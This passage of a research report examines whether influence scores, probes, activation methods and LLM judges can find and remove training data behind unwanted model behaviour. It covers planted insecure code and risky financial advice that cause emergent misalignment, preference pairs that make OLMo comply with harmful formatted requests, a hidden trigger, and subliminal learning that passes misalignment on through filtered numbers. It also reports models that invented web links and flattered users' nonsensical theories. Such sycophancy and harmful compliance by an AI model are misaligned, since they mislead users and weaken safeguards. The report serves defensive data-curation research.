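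The strongest evidence on the accuracy of influence scores does not yet cover features. MAGIC accepts any differentiable measurement, but Ilyas and Engstrom tested it only on losses, and the word-search comparisons also concerned outputs. Sindlinger and colleagues leave Kowal and colleagues' concept-based scores to future work. The existing retraining tests for features are by Kowal and colleagues, on a 7-billion-parameter model, and by Chen, Luo and Pan, on much smaller ones. Both suggest that the top-ranked examples include some that matter, but they do not show that the scores predict how much a feature will weaken when a given set of examples is left out of training.

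### A checklist for testing the scores

A developer can test whether the scores predict the effects of retraining for a particular model and feature before relying on them. The following tests are practical for fine-tuning data, and where they would take too much compute, the developer can run them on a smaller model instead.

1. Remove an equally large random set as a control, matched to the flagged set in length, source and type of response. Otherwise the improvement may come from a change in the mixture, as it may have done when Habibi and colleagues removed only refusals.
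2. Train every version with several seeds, and report the spread. Using the same seeds for both versions is sensible but doesn't replace extra runs. In Speck and Shepard's main comparison, such pairing removed almost none of the variation.
3. Remove the lowest-ranked examples in a separate run. If the scores are right, the feature should fall when the top of the ranking is missing and rise when the bottom is missing. If it moves the same way in both cases, the scores may be tracking something like length or difficulty. If the directions are reversed, the code probably has a sign error.
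4. Try several removal sizes, for instance 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. A feature that does not move at 5% but collapses at 50% suggests redundant examples, whereas a single test at 5% would have suggested that the scores were useless.
5. Run BM25 on the same data, using texts that strongly activate the feature as queries, and remove equally many of its top results. Do the same with a vector filter. Influence scores are worth their extra cost only if removing the examples they flag works better.
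6. Plant some examples that are known to strengthen the feature, in varied wording, along with harmless examples that use the same vocabulary. Check how many of each the scores flag, then remove the flagged examples and retrain to see whether the planted effect disappears.

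## Removing flagged data when the harmful examples are a distinct set

Most removal experiments use planted data, as in the checklist's last test. Researchers mix known harmful examples with harmless ones, so they know which examples a good filter should find. This is the easiest case for data removal, and a method that fails here is unlikely to do better on ordinary data.

### Running the test

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on the mixture and another on the harmless examples alone. Continue only if the mixture produces the behaviour and the harmless examples don't.
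2. Hide the labels, then score and rank every example in the mixture.
3. Remove the top $k$ examples, retrain from the original checkpoint and measure the behaviour.
4. Repeat step 3 with $k$ random examples removed, and again with $k$ examples removed by their true label.

Removal by true label gives the result of a filter that recognises harmful examples perfectly. If $f$ is the share of harmful answers after each retraining, the filter has achieved

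$$\frac{f_{\text{random}}-f_{\text{filter}}}{f_{\text{random}}-f_{\text{label}}}$$

of the available improvement. Zero means no better than chance, and one means as good as knowing the labels.

### Removing data from either end of the ranking

Kowal and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets, each with half benign and half harmful responses. The harmful responses were extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, code with security holes, and school maths with mistakes. In the medical set, for example, someone asks about the pros and cons of skipping insulin. The benign response warns against it, and the harmful one suggests skipping every third dose.

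The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA for one pass over the data, and a language model scored its answers from 0 to 100 on two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They then ranked the examples with each of four methods: Concept Influence, an ordinary influence function, projection difference and the vector filter. For each ranking, they retrained after removing different fractions of the examples from either the top or the bottom.

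Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting, and training on only them raised it. A model trained on the top 10–20% could end up more "evil" than one trained on the full mixture. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full mixture and roughly ten times higher after training on a subset chosen by influence.

Testing both ends is a useful control, but Kowal and colleagues don't describe removing data at random or by true label, so it is hard to tell how much of the available improvement each method achieved.

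They also conclude from the insecure-code result that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment, but the experiment alone doesn't show this. When half the dataset is insecure code, the top fifth can consist entirely of insecure examples, so a model trained on it sees no secure code. A random sample of the same number of insecure examples might have had the same effect. The claim is plausible, since Paulo and colleagues found that some bad advice contributes much more than the rest, but it needs to be tested against such a sample.

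Concept Influence did better than the ordinary influence function on every dataset and for both traits. The evidence for the methods that need less compute was stronger on Llama, where all three direction-based methods beat the ordinary influence function. The vector filter worked especially well there for sycophancy in the opinion and medical data. Training on insecure code did not misalign Llama, so that combination fails step 1 and can't be used to compare filters.

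### OpenAssistant, a real dataset with a small toxic share

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of over 10,000 conversation trees that people wrote and annotated. About 2–3% of it is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part because they had found that the newer Qwen2.5 base model already followed instructions too well to improve much.

Training on the whole dataset raised the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67. It also raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The researchers then ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to the evil trait and trained only on those ranked safest.

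The vector filter, which needs the least compute, did best. The model trained on only the safest 5% of the data still scored 67 on MT-Bench, and its evil score was 0.8, so the filter avoided about five sixths of the increase in that score. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions at very small fractions of the data, though the difference was within the error bars, and did better once the training set included more than 10% of the data.

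This is a good practical result, but it is weak evidence that the filter found the harmful conversations. If the toxic 2–3% caused the increase, removing the worst 5% should have been enough, but the best model was trained after removing 95%. Training on so little data also takes far fewer steps, so the model would probably stay closer to the base model's 0.5 whatever data was used. There is no comparison with a model trained on a random 5%, which might also keep most of the capability. The 0.8 is also the best result from many combinations of method and fraction, and the whole increase was less than two points out of 100.

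### The finance test

Rosser and Lee ran the test with both controls. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 benign conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, and checked that training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment and training on the benign half alone did not. Each filter then removed 6,000 examples from the mixture. To measure misalignment, they sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions and had GPT-4o judge them.

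They compared four filters:

- **EK-FAC** estimated each example's influence on the model's answers, without using a feature as the target.
- **The activation method** measured how fine-tuning had changed the activations on each training example, and how closely that change matched the average change on questions that elicit the behaviour.
- **The probe** was trained on the activations of synthetic responses, which a larger OLMo model had written to show either the behaviour or its opposite.
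- **The LLM judge**, Gemini 3 Flash, read every example and scored it from −5 to 5.

The last column of the table applies the formula above to their results.

| Filter | Finance examples removed | Finance share of remaining data | Misaligned answers | Share of available improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0% | 18.72% | |
| Random | 3,019 | 49.7% | 13.94% | 0% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 29.2% | 12.15% | 13% |
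| Activations | 4,058 | 32.4% | 6.14% | 56% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 23.6% | 2.65% | 81% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 2.7% | 0% | 100% |
| True label | 6,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Removing the examples flagged by EK-FAC cut misalignment by about a third, but removing random examples achieved almost three quarters of that reduction. The remaining gap is 1.8 percentage points. With about 800 answers per model, the standard error on such a difference is about 1.7 points, before counting variation between training runs. EK-FAC's choice of examples may therefore have added nothing here beyond the effect of shrinking the dataset.

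More surprisingly, EK-FAC's model gave misaligned answers twice as often as the activation method's, even though EK-FAC removed 191 more finance examples. Perhaps the activation method removed the finance examples that matter most, or the two training runs differed by chance. To find out, one could retrain on several random mixtures of 1,751 finance and 4,249 benign examples, the numbers EK-FAC left. If those models were also misaligned about 12% of the time, EK-FAC would have been no better than chance at picking the more harmful finance examples. The same test with the activation method's numbers would show whether that method was better than chance.

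The judge missed 163 finance examples, and the retrained model still gave no misaligned answers. The 163 may still have had an effect, because a feature's activation can rise before the behaviour appears, as the toxic persona's did in OpenAI's mixtures. It is therefore worth measuring the feature even after a filter has reduced the behaviour to zero, because the filtered model may still differ from one trained on clean data.

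Rosser and Lee did not test Concept Influence, so EK-FAC's poor result is evidence against filtering by influence on outputs, but only indirect evidence against filtering by influence on a feature. The probe, which did well, is the filter most similar to the feature-based methods in earlier sections.

### Filtering by closeness to toxic SAE features

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, built a filter from SAE features and compared it with a judge. The filter comes from their explanation of emergent misalignment. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activation by $\alpha\, d_{\text{insecure}}$, along the direction for insecure code. Another feature with direction $d_j$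 then changes by about

$$\Delta f_j \approx \alpha\,\langle d_j, d_{\text{insecure}}\rangle.$$

If two features have unit-length directions with a cosine of 0.2, raising the first feature raises the second by a fifth as much. A feature for toxic language could therefore grow stronger even if none of the training examples is toxic.

To check whether the directions overlap in this way, Minegishi and colleagues selected the 100 SAE features that best predicted whether a text was toxic, and did the same for insecure and for secure code. In Gemma 2 2B, the best matches between insecure-code and toxic features had an average cosine similarity of 0.209, compared with 0.047 for secure code. Features for bad health, career and legal advice were closer to the toxic ones (0.25 to 0.28), while those for good advice stayed around 0.05. The insecure-code features were also closer to the toxic ones than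 the secure-code features were in four other models. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, since they did not change the distance between features to see whether misalignment followed.

The filter scores each training example by the cosine between its activation and the toxic features' decoder vectors, so it closely resembles the vector filter. It was tested on a mixture of secure and insecure code by removing the highest-scoring half, retraining the model and counting its misaligned answers.

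| Training data | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 62 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 53 |
| Half removed by LLM judge | 59 | not reported |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 27 |

The filter clearly beats random removal in both models. Its apparent tie with the judge is less informative, because the judge had a poor prompt. The prompt listed violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning as the unsafe categories, and excluded code that was merely buggy or badly written. One of the insecure examples is a short script that gives every user full access to a log file. Most people would call that badly written, so a judge following the prompt would not flag it. Asking the judge directly about security holes would have been a fairer test.

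Training on secure code alone also produced misaligned answers, 56 in the 2B model and 16 in the 9B model. If those counts are comparable with the ones in the table, filtering the 2B model's training data worked about as well as removing examples by their true labels could have.

The perplexity figures suggest instead that the toxic-feature filter may have left much of the insecure code in place and removed mainly the part that causes misalignment. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here insecure code. It was 1.766 after random removal, 1.820 after the judge's filtering and 1.760 after filtering by toxic features. Removing most of the insecure code should make the model noticeably worse at predicting it, as the judge's filtering apparently did. Selective removal by the toxic-feature filter would be the more interesting result, but confirming it requires counting the insecure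 examples each filter removed.

### When the harmful examples are rare

Few developers will face a dataset in which half the examples are harmful. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study on denoised representations, tests a much smaller share, with fewer than 100 unsafe responses planted among about 41,800 conversations, or roughly 0.2%. The researchers ranked the data by how closely each example's gradient matched those of a few confirmed unsafe examples, removed the top 100, and retrained the model. The method uses no internal features, but it allows a comparison with classifiers that use only the text.

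In one experiment, the planted data made Llama 3 8B comply with 50% of unsafe test prompts. Retraining on filtered data reduced this to 15% when the classifier WildGuard did the filtering and to 5% when the filter used gradients, even though WildGuard had found slightly more of the planted examples. This fits Paulo and colleagues' earlier comparison with WildGuard. However, there were only 20 test prompts, so the two results differ by only two answers. With a second set of planted examples, the model complied with 28 of 30 prompts (93.3%), and the best filter reduced this only to 26 (86.7%).

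*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, reports the same ordering in one of its settings. Removing the top 30 examples ranked by gradient similarity made the retrained model safer than removing the top 30 ranked by WildGuard. Varying the share of harmful data would show where each method stops working. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced an early activation-based filter, varied this share when testing how well harmful examples could be detected.

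### What features add when a judge can read the data

Lower cost is the best-supported reason to look inside the model instead of using the judge, which had a perfect result in the finance test. When Rosser and Lee scored data for several behaviours, the judge was the most expensive method, while the probe was much cheaper and achieved 81% of the available improvement. Gradient methods do not offer the same saving. EK-FAC was the second most expensive method, at about two hours on eight H200 GPUs for their main dataset, and the least effective.

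Retraining cost more than any of the scoring methods, so for a dataset of 12,000 examples a developer may as well pay for the judge. For millions of examples, running the judge only on those flagged by a probe would save money but could miss bad examples. In the finance test, this would have halved the cost of the judge, because the probe flagged half the data, but it would have missed 1,417 of the finance examples. Even if the judge had caught every bad example in the flagged half, 19% of the remaining data would still have been bad. A looser cutoff for the probe would miss fewer bad examples but cost more.

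Filtering by features might also catch harm that is not visible in the text. Minegishi and colleagues discuss an extreme case from Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told one model that it loved owls, had it generate numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls, although a judge reading the numbers would have had no reason to flag them. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the features for these numbers may lie close to owl-related features, but they did not try their filter on such data.

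Gender bias is a more ordinary example. Pan and colleagues mixed 150 biased examples into 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations, which made the model worse at recognising female physicians than male ones. A moderation classifier would not flag a biography of a nurse. Removing the top 100 examples by gradient similarity cut the gap in recognition rates from 0.08 to 0.02 in Gemma 2 9B, the same gap as training on unbiased data. In Llama 3 8B, it only cut the gap from 0.16 to 0.14, while training on unbiased data gave a gap of 0.04.

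That is some evidence for using information from the model, but the information came from gradients. The evidence for using features is weaker. Concept Influence handled the faulty maths solutions, which don't look "evil", better than the vector filter did. But a judge asked to check the arithmetic would presumably have found most of them, and Kowal and colleagues did not compare their methods with a judge. A stronger argument for features is that a judge needs to know what to look for. Comparing crosscoders before and after training exposed the examples behind a hidden trigger without any description of the behaviour, though only in a tiny story model.

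The remaining argument for using features is that they give a reason for each flag. The SAE groups described earlier do this by attaching a label such as "conspiracy theories" to a set of influential examples. A judge can give reasons too, and Rosser and Lee prompted theirs to quote the relevant passages and explain how they might reinforce the behaviour. Such an explanation is easy to check against the text, but it is still a guess about what training on the text would do. Almost no one has tested whether reasons based on features lead to better decisions. In a small curation test by Habibi and colleagues, human reviewers who used them did better than an automatic rule, but the test had no random control.

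### What planted data cannot show

Goodfire points out that existing attribution benchmarks, including the one by Kowal and colleagues, rely on deliberately poisoned data. The harmful examples then come from a separate source and usually differ from the rest in ways unrelated to harm. In the finance test, every harmful example gives financial advice, while the benign ones are general conversations. A filter that removed anything about investing could have matched the judge without detecting bad advice, although the judge itself was instructed to ignore the topic. Adding sound financial advice to the benign half would test whether any of the filters depended on topic.

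Kowal and colleagues' datasets contain good and bad responses on the same subjects, which removes most of this problem. Differences in style remain, though. In the printed examples from the opinions set, the benign responses say that an AI has no personal opinions, and the harmful ones make confident claims with invented statistics. Searching for a phrase such as "as an AI" might separate many of the benign responses from the harmful ones, so the checklist's word-search comparison is especially worth running on planted data.

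Planted data also guarantees that removing the right examples will work, because researchers choose a harmful set that causes the behaviour and a benign set that doesn't. An ordinary dataset may contain no subset that causes the behaviour. When Rosser and Lee applied the same kinds of filter to ordinary post-training data, the filters mostly did no better than random removal.

Even where a harmful subset exists, its size is usually unknown. Rosser and Lee could remove exactly 6,000 examples because they had added 6,000 harmful ones themselves. Even with a perfect ranking, removing only 3,000 would have left a dataset that was one-third harmful, about the same share as the activation method left. Removing 9,000 would have discarded half of the good data along with the harmful examples. A developer without labels has to find the right cutoff by retraining at several sizes, and retraining takes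 more compute than any other part of the procedure.

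## Removing flagged data from ordinary post-training sets

Results on deliberately planted behaviour depend partly on how the researchers planted it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that regenerating the training data for one behaviour by a different procedure made it consistently harder to read from the models' internals. Studying behaviour that nobody planted avoids this problem, but nobody knows which examples caused it, so a developer can judge a filter only by retraining on the filtered data. Two studies did this with post-training data for the open OLMo models. Filtering cut a harmful behaviour by well over half in one study but failed for six of seven behaviours in the other.

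### Compliance with formatted requests in OLMo 2

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire studied how OLMo 2 7B responds to a request for help smearing a competitor. The SFT checkpoint refused in all 100 samples, with or without a 50-word limit. The DPO checkpoint also refused the bare request every time, but complied in 95% of samples with the word limit. Adding an instruction about length, tone or format to other harmful requests had a similar effect, which was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

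To find the preference pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri built two kinds of vector. The behaviour difference vector $b$ describes what changed in the model's answers. The datapoint difference vector $d_i$ describes what pair $i$ rewards:

$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{x}\big[a(x,y_{\text{DPO}}) - a(x,y_{\text{SFT}})\big], \qquad d_i = a(x_i,y_i^{\text{accepted}}) - a(x_i,y_i^{\text{rejected}}).$$

Here $a(x,y)$ is the average activation when the SFT checkpoint reads prompt $x$ with response $y$. The SFT checkpoint reads all the responses, including those the DPO checkpoint wrote, so the vectors reflect differences between texts rather than between two models' internals. Each pair's score is the cosine similarity between $d_i$ and $b$.

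This is projection difference with the rejected response as the comparison, except that the cosine also divides by the length of $d_i$. A pair whose difference has length 10 and projection 3 scores 0.3, while one with length 2 and projection 1.8 scores 0.9. The score therefore favours pairs whose responses differ mainly in compliance over pairs that also differ in many other ways.

To select the 150 prompts, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, then attached up to three of 12 formatting instructions to each. They kept a request only if the DPO checkpoint sometimes answered the formatted version harmfully but always answered the bare version harmlessly, and the SFT checkpoint answered both versions harmlessly every time. Adding the resulting vector to the SFT checkpoint at layer 20 made it comply with formatted requests but hardly affected its answers to bare ones. So the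 vector drives harmful compliance with formatted requests, not harmful compliance in general.

In each of the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted response complies with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refuses. One request is for a crude comic trading card about a real quarterback, and another is for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted response refuses a similar request, such as one for a sarcastic critique of a children's programme, so the dataset gives contradictory training signals.

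That may be an accident of how Ai2 built the dataset. Up to 20 language models answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric, and the highest-graded answer became the accepted one. A refusal doesn't follow the word limit or the user's other instructions, so GPT-4o would probably grade it lower whenever the rubric emphasized following instructions.

### What removing the pairs achieved

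Xiao and Aranguri edited the 378,000 pairs in three ways and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint each time. They tested the resulting models on 120 formatted harmful requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No noticeable change in maths or instruction following; slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
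| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at maths; slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

The falls are relative to a model retrained on the unedited data, so more than a third of the behaviour remained after the first edit. The post's main text says that filtering does not hurt the over-refusal score, and its appendix reports the slight increase.

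Filtering was easier because some of the data favoured compliance and some favoured refusal. Suppose 30,000 pairs favour compliance and 20,000 similar ones favour refusal. Deleting half of the first group leaves refusal ahead by 5,000. When data contains opposing lessons, a filter only has to change which lesson is more common, which takes far fewer deletions than removing every example of the behaviour. If refusal had become the more common lesson, one would expect a slight rise in over-refusal.

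At 30,000 removals, the probe (the vector $b$) beat both an LLM judge and LESS, the gradient method, adapted to preference pairs. The judge ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. At the smallest removal size, however, both alternatives beat the probe. This may be because the probe's top-ranked pairs are near-copies of one another, or because they resemble the behaviour more than they cause it. A developer who can delete only a few thousand pairs has no reason from this study to prefer the probe.

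#### The cost of the probe

Ranking the full dataset took about 12 GPU-hours ($30) with the probe and 128 GPU-hours ($320) with LESS, while the judge cost $500 in API fees. Goodfire therefore describes the probe as ten times cheaper "once trained", which excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts. To find them, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instruction, from two checkpoints. GPT-5-mini had to score all 3.2 million answers, compared with the 756,000 responses the judge scored in the dataset. At the same price per response, the search would have cost about $2,100. This cost would also apply to LESS, which used the same prompts.

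A smaller search might have worked just as well, and a developer who already has prompts that trigger the behaviour can skip the search. A developer who has only a vague complaint about one behaviour might still need fewer resources with the judge.

#### Removing whole source models

For the last edit, Xiao and Aranguri calculated how often each source model's accepted responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair in which one of the four models that appeared most often wrote either the accepted or the rejected response. A developer can use this result before collecting more data by leaving those models out.

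The 84% is less impressive than it looks, though. If the 20 models contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would involve at least one of any four models, or roughly 140,000 pairs instead of 30,000. The researchers also tried four ways of ranking the pairs, and each picked out a different set of four models. The best set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 prompts individually and keeps the highest similarity. If the source models differed sharply in how much they contributed, the rankings would probably agree more. Dropping several random sets of four models would show how much of the improvement depends on which four are dropped.

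### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, before it had become a chat model. Full SFT was too expensive to repeat dozens of times, so they trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's real SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that the published chat model shows:

- using bold text and similar formatting
- giving both sides of an argument
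- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling distressed users that their feelings are valid
- refusing a harmful request and steering the user elsewhere

The researchers scored every example for each behaviour with EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activation changes and an LLM judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with random removal of equally many examples. Targeted removal clearly reduced refusal, but for the other six behaviours it did little or no better than random removal. The same methods, apart from EK-FAC, had worked on planted financial advice, so faulty code probably doesn't explain the weak results.

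The most striking failure was that removing 2,500 documents chosen for this behaviour did not change how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. Only about 50 documents, or 0.2% of the examples, combine the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". A simpler experiment would be to delete the 300 or so documents that contain the word "feeling". If the model still used the phrase, the failure could not be blamed on the scores missing the relevant examples.

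Removing the examples that the probe flagged for ethical frameworks greatly reduced that behaviour, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours. The run had failed to produce a working assistant, so the reduction did not show that the filtering had worked. Measuring a few unrelated behaviours after each retraining would catch such cases.

#### Training only on code

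Rosser and Lee next trained adapters on a single kind of data instead of removing examples. They used either coding problems or reasoning and science problems. Most of the seven behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of giving both sides. Examples of sorting a list or querying a database seem unlikely to teach a model either of these.

Refusal did not increase after this narrow training, but it rose again when the researchers added the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or probe had flagged for refusal. This complements the evidence from deletion, because it shows that the flagged examples can produce the behaviour, not just that the behaviour weakens without them.

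Bold formatting was even simpler to test, because deleting every pair of asterisks removes all the bold text from the training data without scores. The retrained model used bold in as many of its answers as before. But models trained only on code or reasoning problems used bold less, so something in the other data must encourage it. Perhaps the layout of a chatty answer, with its short sections and lists, is enough to make a model use the bold text it learned in mid-training.

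#### How far the negative result goes

Only 49% of the answers from Rosser and Lee's assistant scored above zero on a test of whether they were usable assistant replies, compared with 98% for the published model. Models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower on this test too. Removing any data can therefore reduce all the behaviours at once by making the model a worse assistant, so a modest effect of targeted removal would be difficult to see.

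The evaluations were also small, with 100 questions per behaviour. If half the answers show a behaviour, the standard error on the difference between two models is about seven percentage points. The study can rule out the large reductions the researchers expected, but not a reduction of five or ten points.

The adapter is a more serious limitation. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with insecure code, adapter training engaged a misalignment persona that full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Adapters may tend to switch the model into an existing character where full fine-tuning would teach separate habits. Real SFT may also teach things that training on a 1% sample teaches only weakly. Repeating the test for a single behaviour with full fine-tuning would be more useful than testing further behaviours with adapters.

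### Why refusal might be different

Both successful filters concern refusal. Xiao and Aranguri removed pairs that weakened it, while Rosser and Lee removed examples that taught it. These results are limited evidence that filtering works for behaviour in general.

A later Goodfire project supports the suspicion that refusal is a special case. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to find concepts that distinguish accepted from rejected responses in Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. Preference training on Dolci made models easier to jailbreak. Ai2 (2026), which created the data, says that part of this effect came from pairs in which the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of these pairs present the request as fiction, for example by asking the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics.

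According to Goodfire's account of the project, changing the data or the training restored the refusals while keeping most of the gain in general ability. The trained models also invented web links when users asked for resources on sensitive topics, and they praised users for nonsensical theories of physics. The interventions only partly reduced these two behaviors, even though the team had located the clusters of pairs responsible.

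#### Behaviour the model already had

Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that most of the seven behaviours belong to an assistant character OLMo 3 had already acquired. The model's mid-training included 100 billion tokens of maths, code, reasoning and instruction data, some of it from the same collection Ai2 later reused for SFT. If so, almost any further assistant data would bring out the whole character.

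They tested this by starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay", which makes it more likely to answer, and by separately counting only its usable answers. They also cut off a chat model's response just before the behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue it. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

| Behaviour | Appears after training only on code or reasoning | Already in the mid-trained model | Filtering beats random removal |
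|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly | Yes | Largely | No |
| Bold formatting | Less strongly | Partly | No |
| Validating feelings | Less strongly | Partly | No |
| Refusal | No | No | Yes |

If a model already had a behaviour before SFT, no small set of SFT examples created it, and every example that makes the model act as an assistant helps bring it out. Suppose 2,000 such examples are enough. If the developer deletes any 6,250 of the 25,000, the remaining 18,750 are still more than nine times as many as the model needs. This is the linking relation from the start of the report, with the whole dataset as the link.

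Validating feelings fits this pattern less well. The mid-trained model did not reliably continue a response that way, so Rosser and Lee believe SFT taught the behaviour, yet the filters could not remove it. When they started from an earlier checkpoint, before mid-training, removing 10% of the data did weaken it somewhat. This is consistent with the idea that an established assistant character makes filtering harder, but the evidence is one behaviour in one comparison.

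Nobody has yet looked for the assistant character among the model's features. If the explanation is right, the mid-trained model should have a direction for it, training on code alone should strengthen that direction, and steering with it should bring out the six stubborn behaviours without any SFT. Testing all three predictions would take less computation than Rosser and Lee's retraining runs.

#### A signal spread over all the data

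Alternatively, SFT does teach these behaviours, but through small contributions from nearly every example. A coding answer might faintly reflect its writer's habits, such as weighing two approaches before choosing one. Removing the top quarter of the data would then weaken the behaviour by about a quarter, nearly the same as removing a random quarter.

In principle, the way a behaviour declines as data is removed distinguishes the explanations. An existing character should survive until very little data is left and then disappear, while a spread-out signal should fade steadily. Rosser and Lee removed increasing amounts of data for one behaviour, giving both sides of an argument, and found that targeted and random removal reduced it similarly. This seems to favour the spread-out signal, but a model trained on less data was also a worse assistant. A more informative test would replace the coding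 answers with answers to the same problems from a very different source. This would remove traces of the original writers, but an existing character should still emerge.

Bhalla and colleagues provide some evidence that diffuse traits are difficult to filter even when SFT is known to have taught them. They planted five traits, including cheerfulness, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins, by rewriting the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts and generating new accepted and rejected responses for 5% of the preference prompts. For the broad traits, removing the tokens that expressed them was less reliable than other interventions. Formality affects the whole sentence, so it is harder to delete word by word than mentions of goblins.

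### Traits that leave no visible trace in the data

Data can also carry a trait that nobody could find by reading it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write numbers, discarded any output that was not a plain sequence of numbers, and trained a second copy on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a model that had not been told to love owls had no such effect.

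Harmful traits can also spread through filtered data. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write numbers and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Training on the misaligned model's reasoning about school maths problems had a similar effect (about 8%, against less than 1% for the controls), even after the researchers filtered out wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

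#### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues prove that the effect follows from gradient descent when the two models start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. The idea is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Suppose the teacher has taken a small step $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\nabla L_T$ to reduce some loss $L_T$, such as the loss on texts about loving owls. On an unrelated input, its outputs change by about $K\Delta_T$, where $K$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one step towards those outputs moves by

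$$\Delta_S = \eta K^\top K\Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \langle \Delta_S,\Delta_T\rangle = \eta\,\lVert K\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Except in a special case, the student moves partly in the direction of the teacher's step, which lowers $L_T$ for the student too. Even in the special case, it does not move against the teacher's step. This result does not depend on the content of the input. However, the theorem covers only one small step and does not give the size of the effect, so it cannot guarantee that a full training run will pass on a noticeable trait.

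If every sequence pushes the student slightly in the same direction, no score can trace the trait to a short list of examples. The developer's only practical clue may be where the data came from. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations examine the origins of data and models as well as behaviour.

#### When it happens

The need for a shared starting point greatly limits subliminal learning. Numbers generated by one model did not affect a student with a different base model, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their initial parameters. Other families of models probably wrote most of OLMo's SFT responses. If so, subliminal learning in this sense is a poor explanation for Rosser and Lee's results, and the spread-out signal would have to consist of habits that are at least faintly visible in the text. Subliminal learning is a greater concern for a company that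 trains each model on its predecessor's outputs.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) found that subliminal learning is fragile in open models. With Qwen2.5 7B, the effect rose and then fell as the adapter's rank increased, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. After training at rank 32 on numbers generated by a model with a preference for wolves, Qwen mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the training system prompt and 19.9% with a different one. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9%.

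OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test whether the same holds for the GPT models in the main experiments. Their title may therefore overstate their findings. Still, preferences for owls, eagles and wolves transferred most strongly at rank 64, the rank that Rosser and Lee used. This is another reason to repeat the OLMo 3 study without an adapter.

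Nief and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Schrodi and colleagues, which found the signal in the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of the training loss removed the effect. So a filter can work on data that looks innocent, but the developer needs access to the teacher and has to know or guess what trait it had.

### An internal reading that led to faulty data

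Developers rarely describe how they debug their own training data, but Anthropic has published one detailed account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language.

The researchers read the model's activations with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two other language models. The first turns an activation into a paragraph of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that paragraph alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method's output is text, so someone can read it without first working out what each feature represents, as they would have to with an SAE's fixed list of features.

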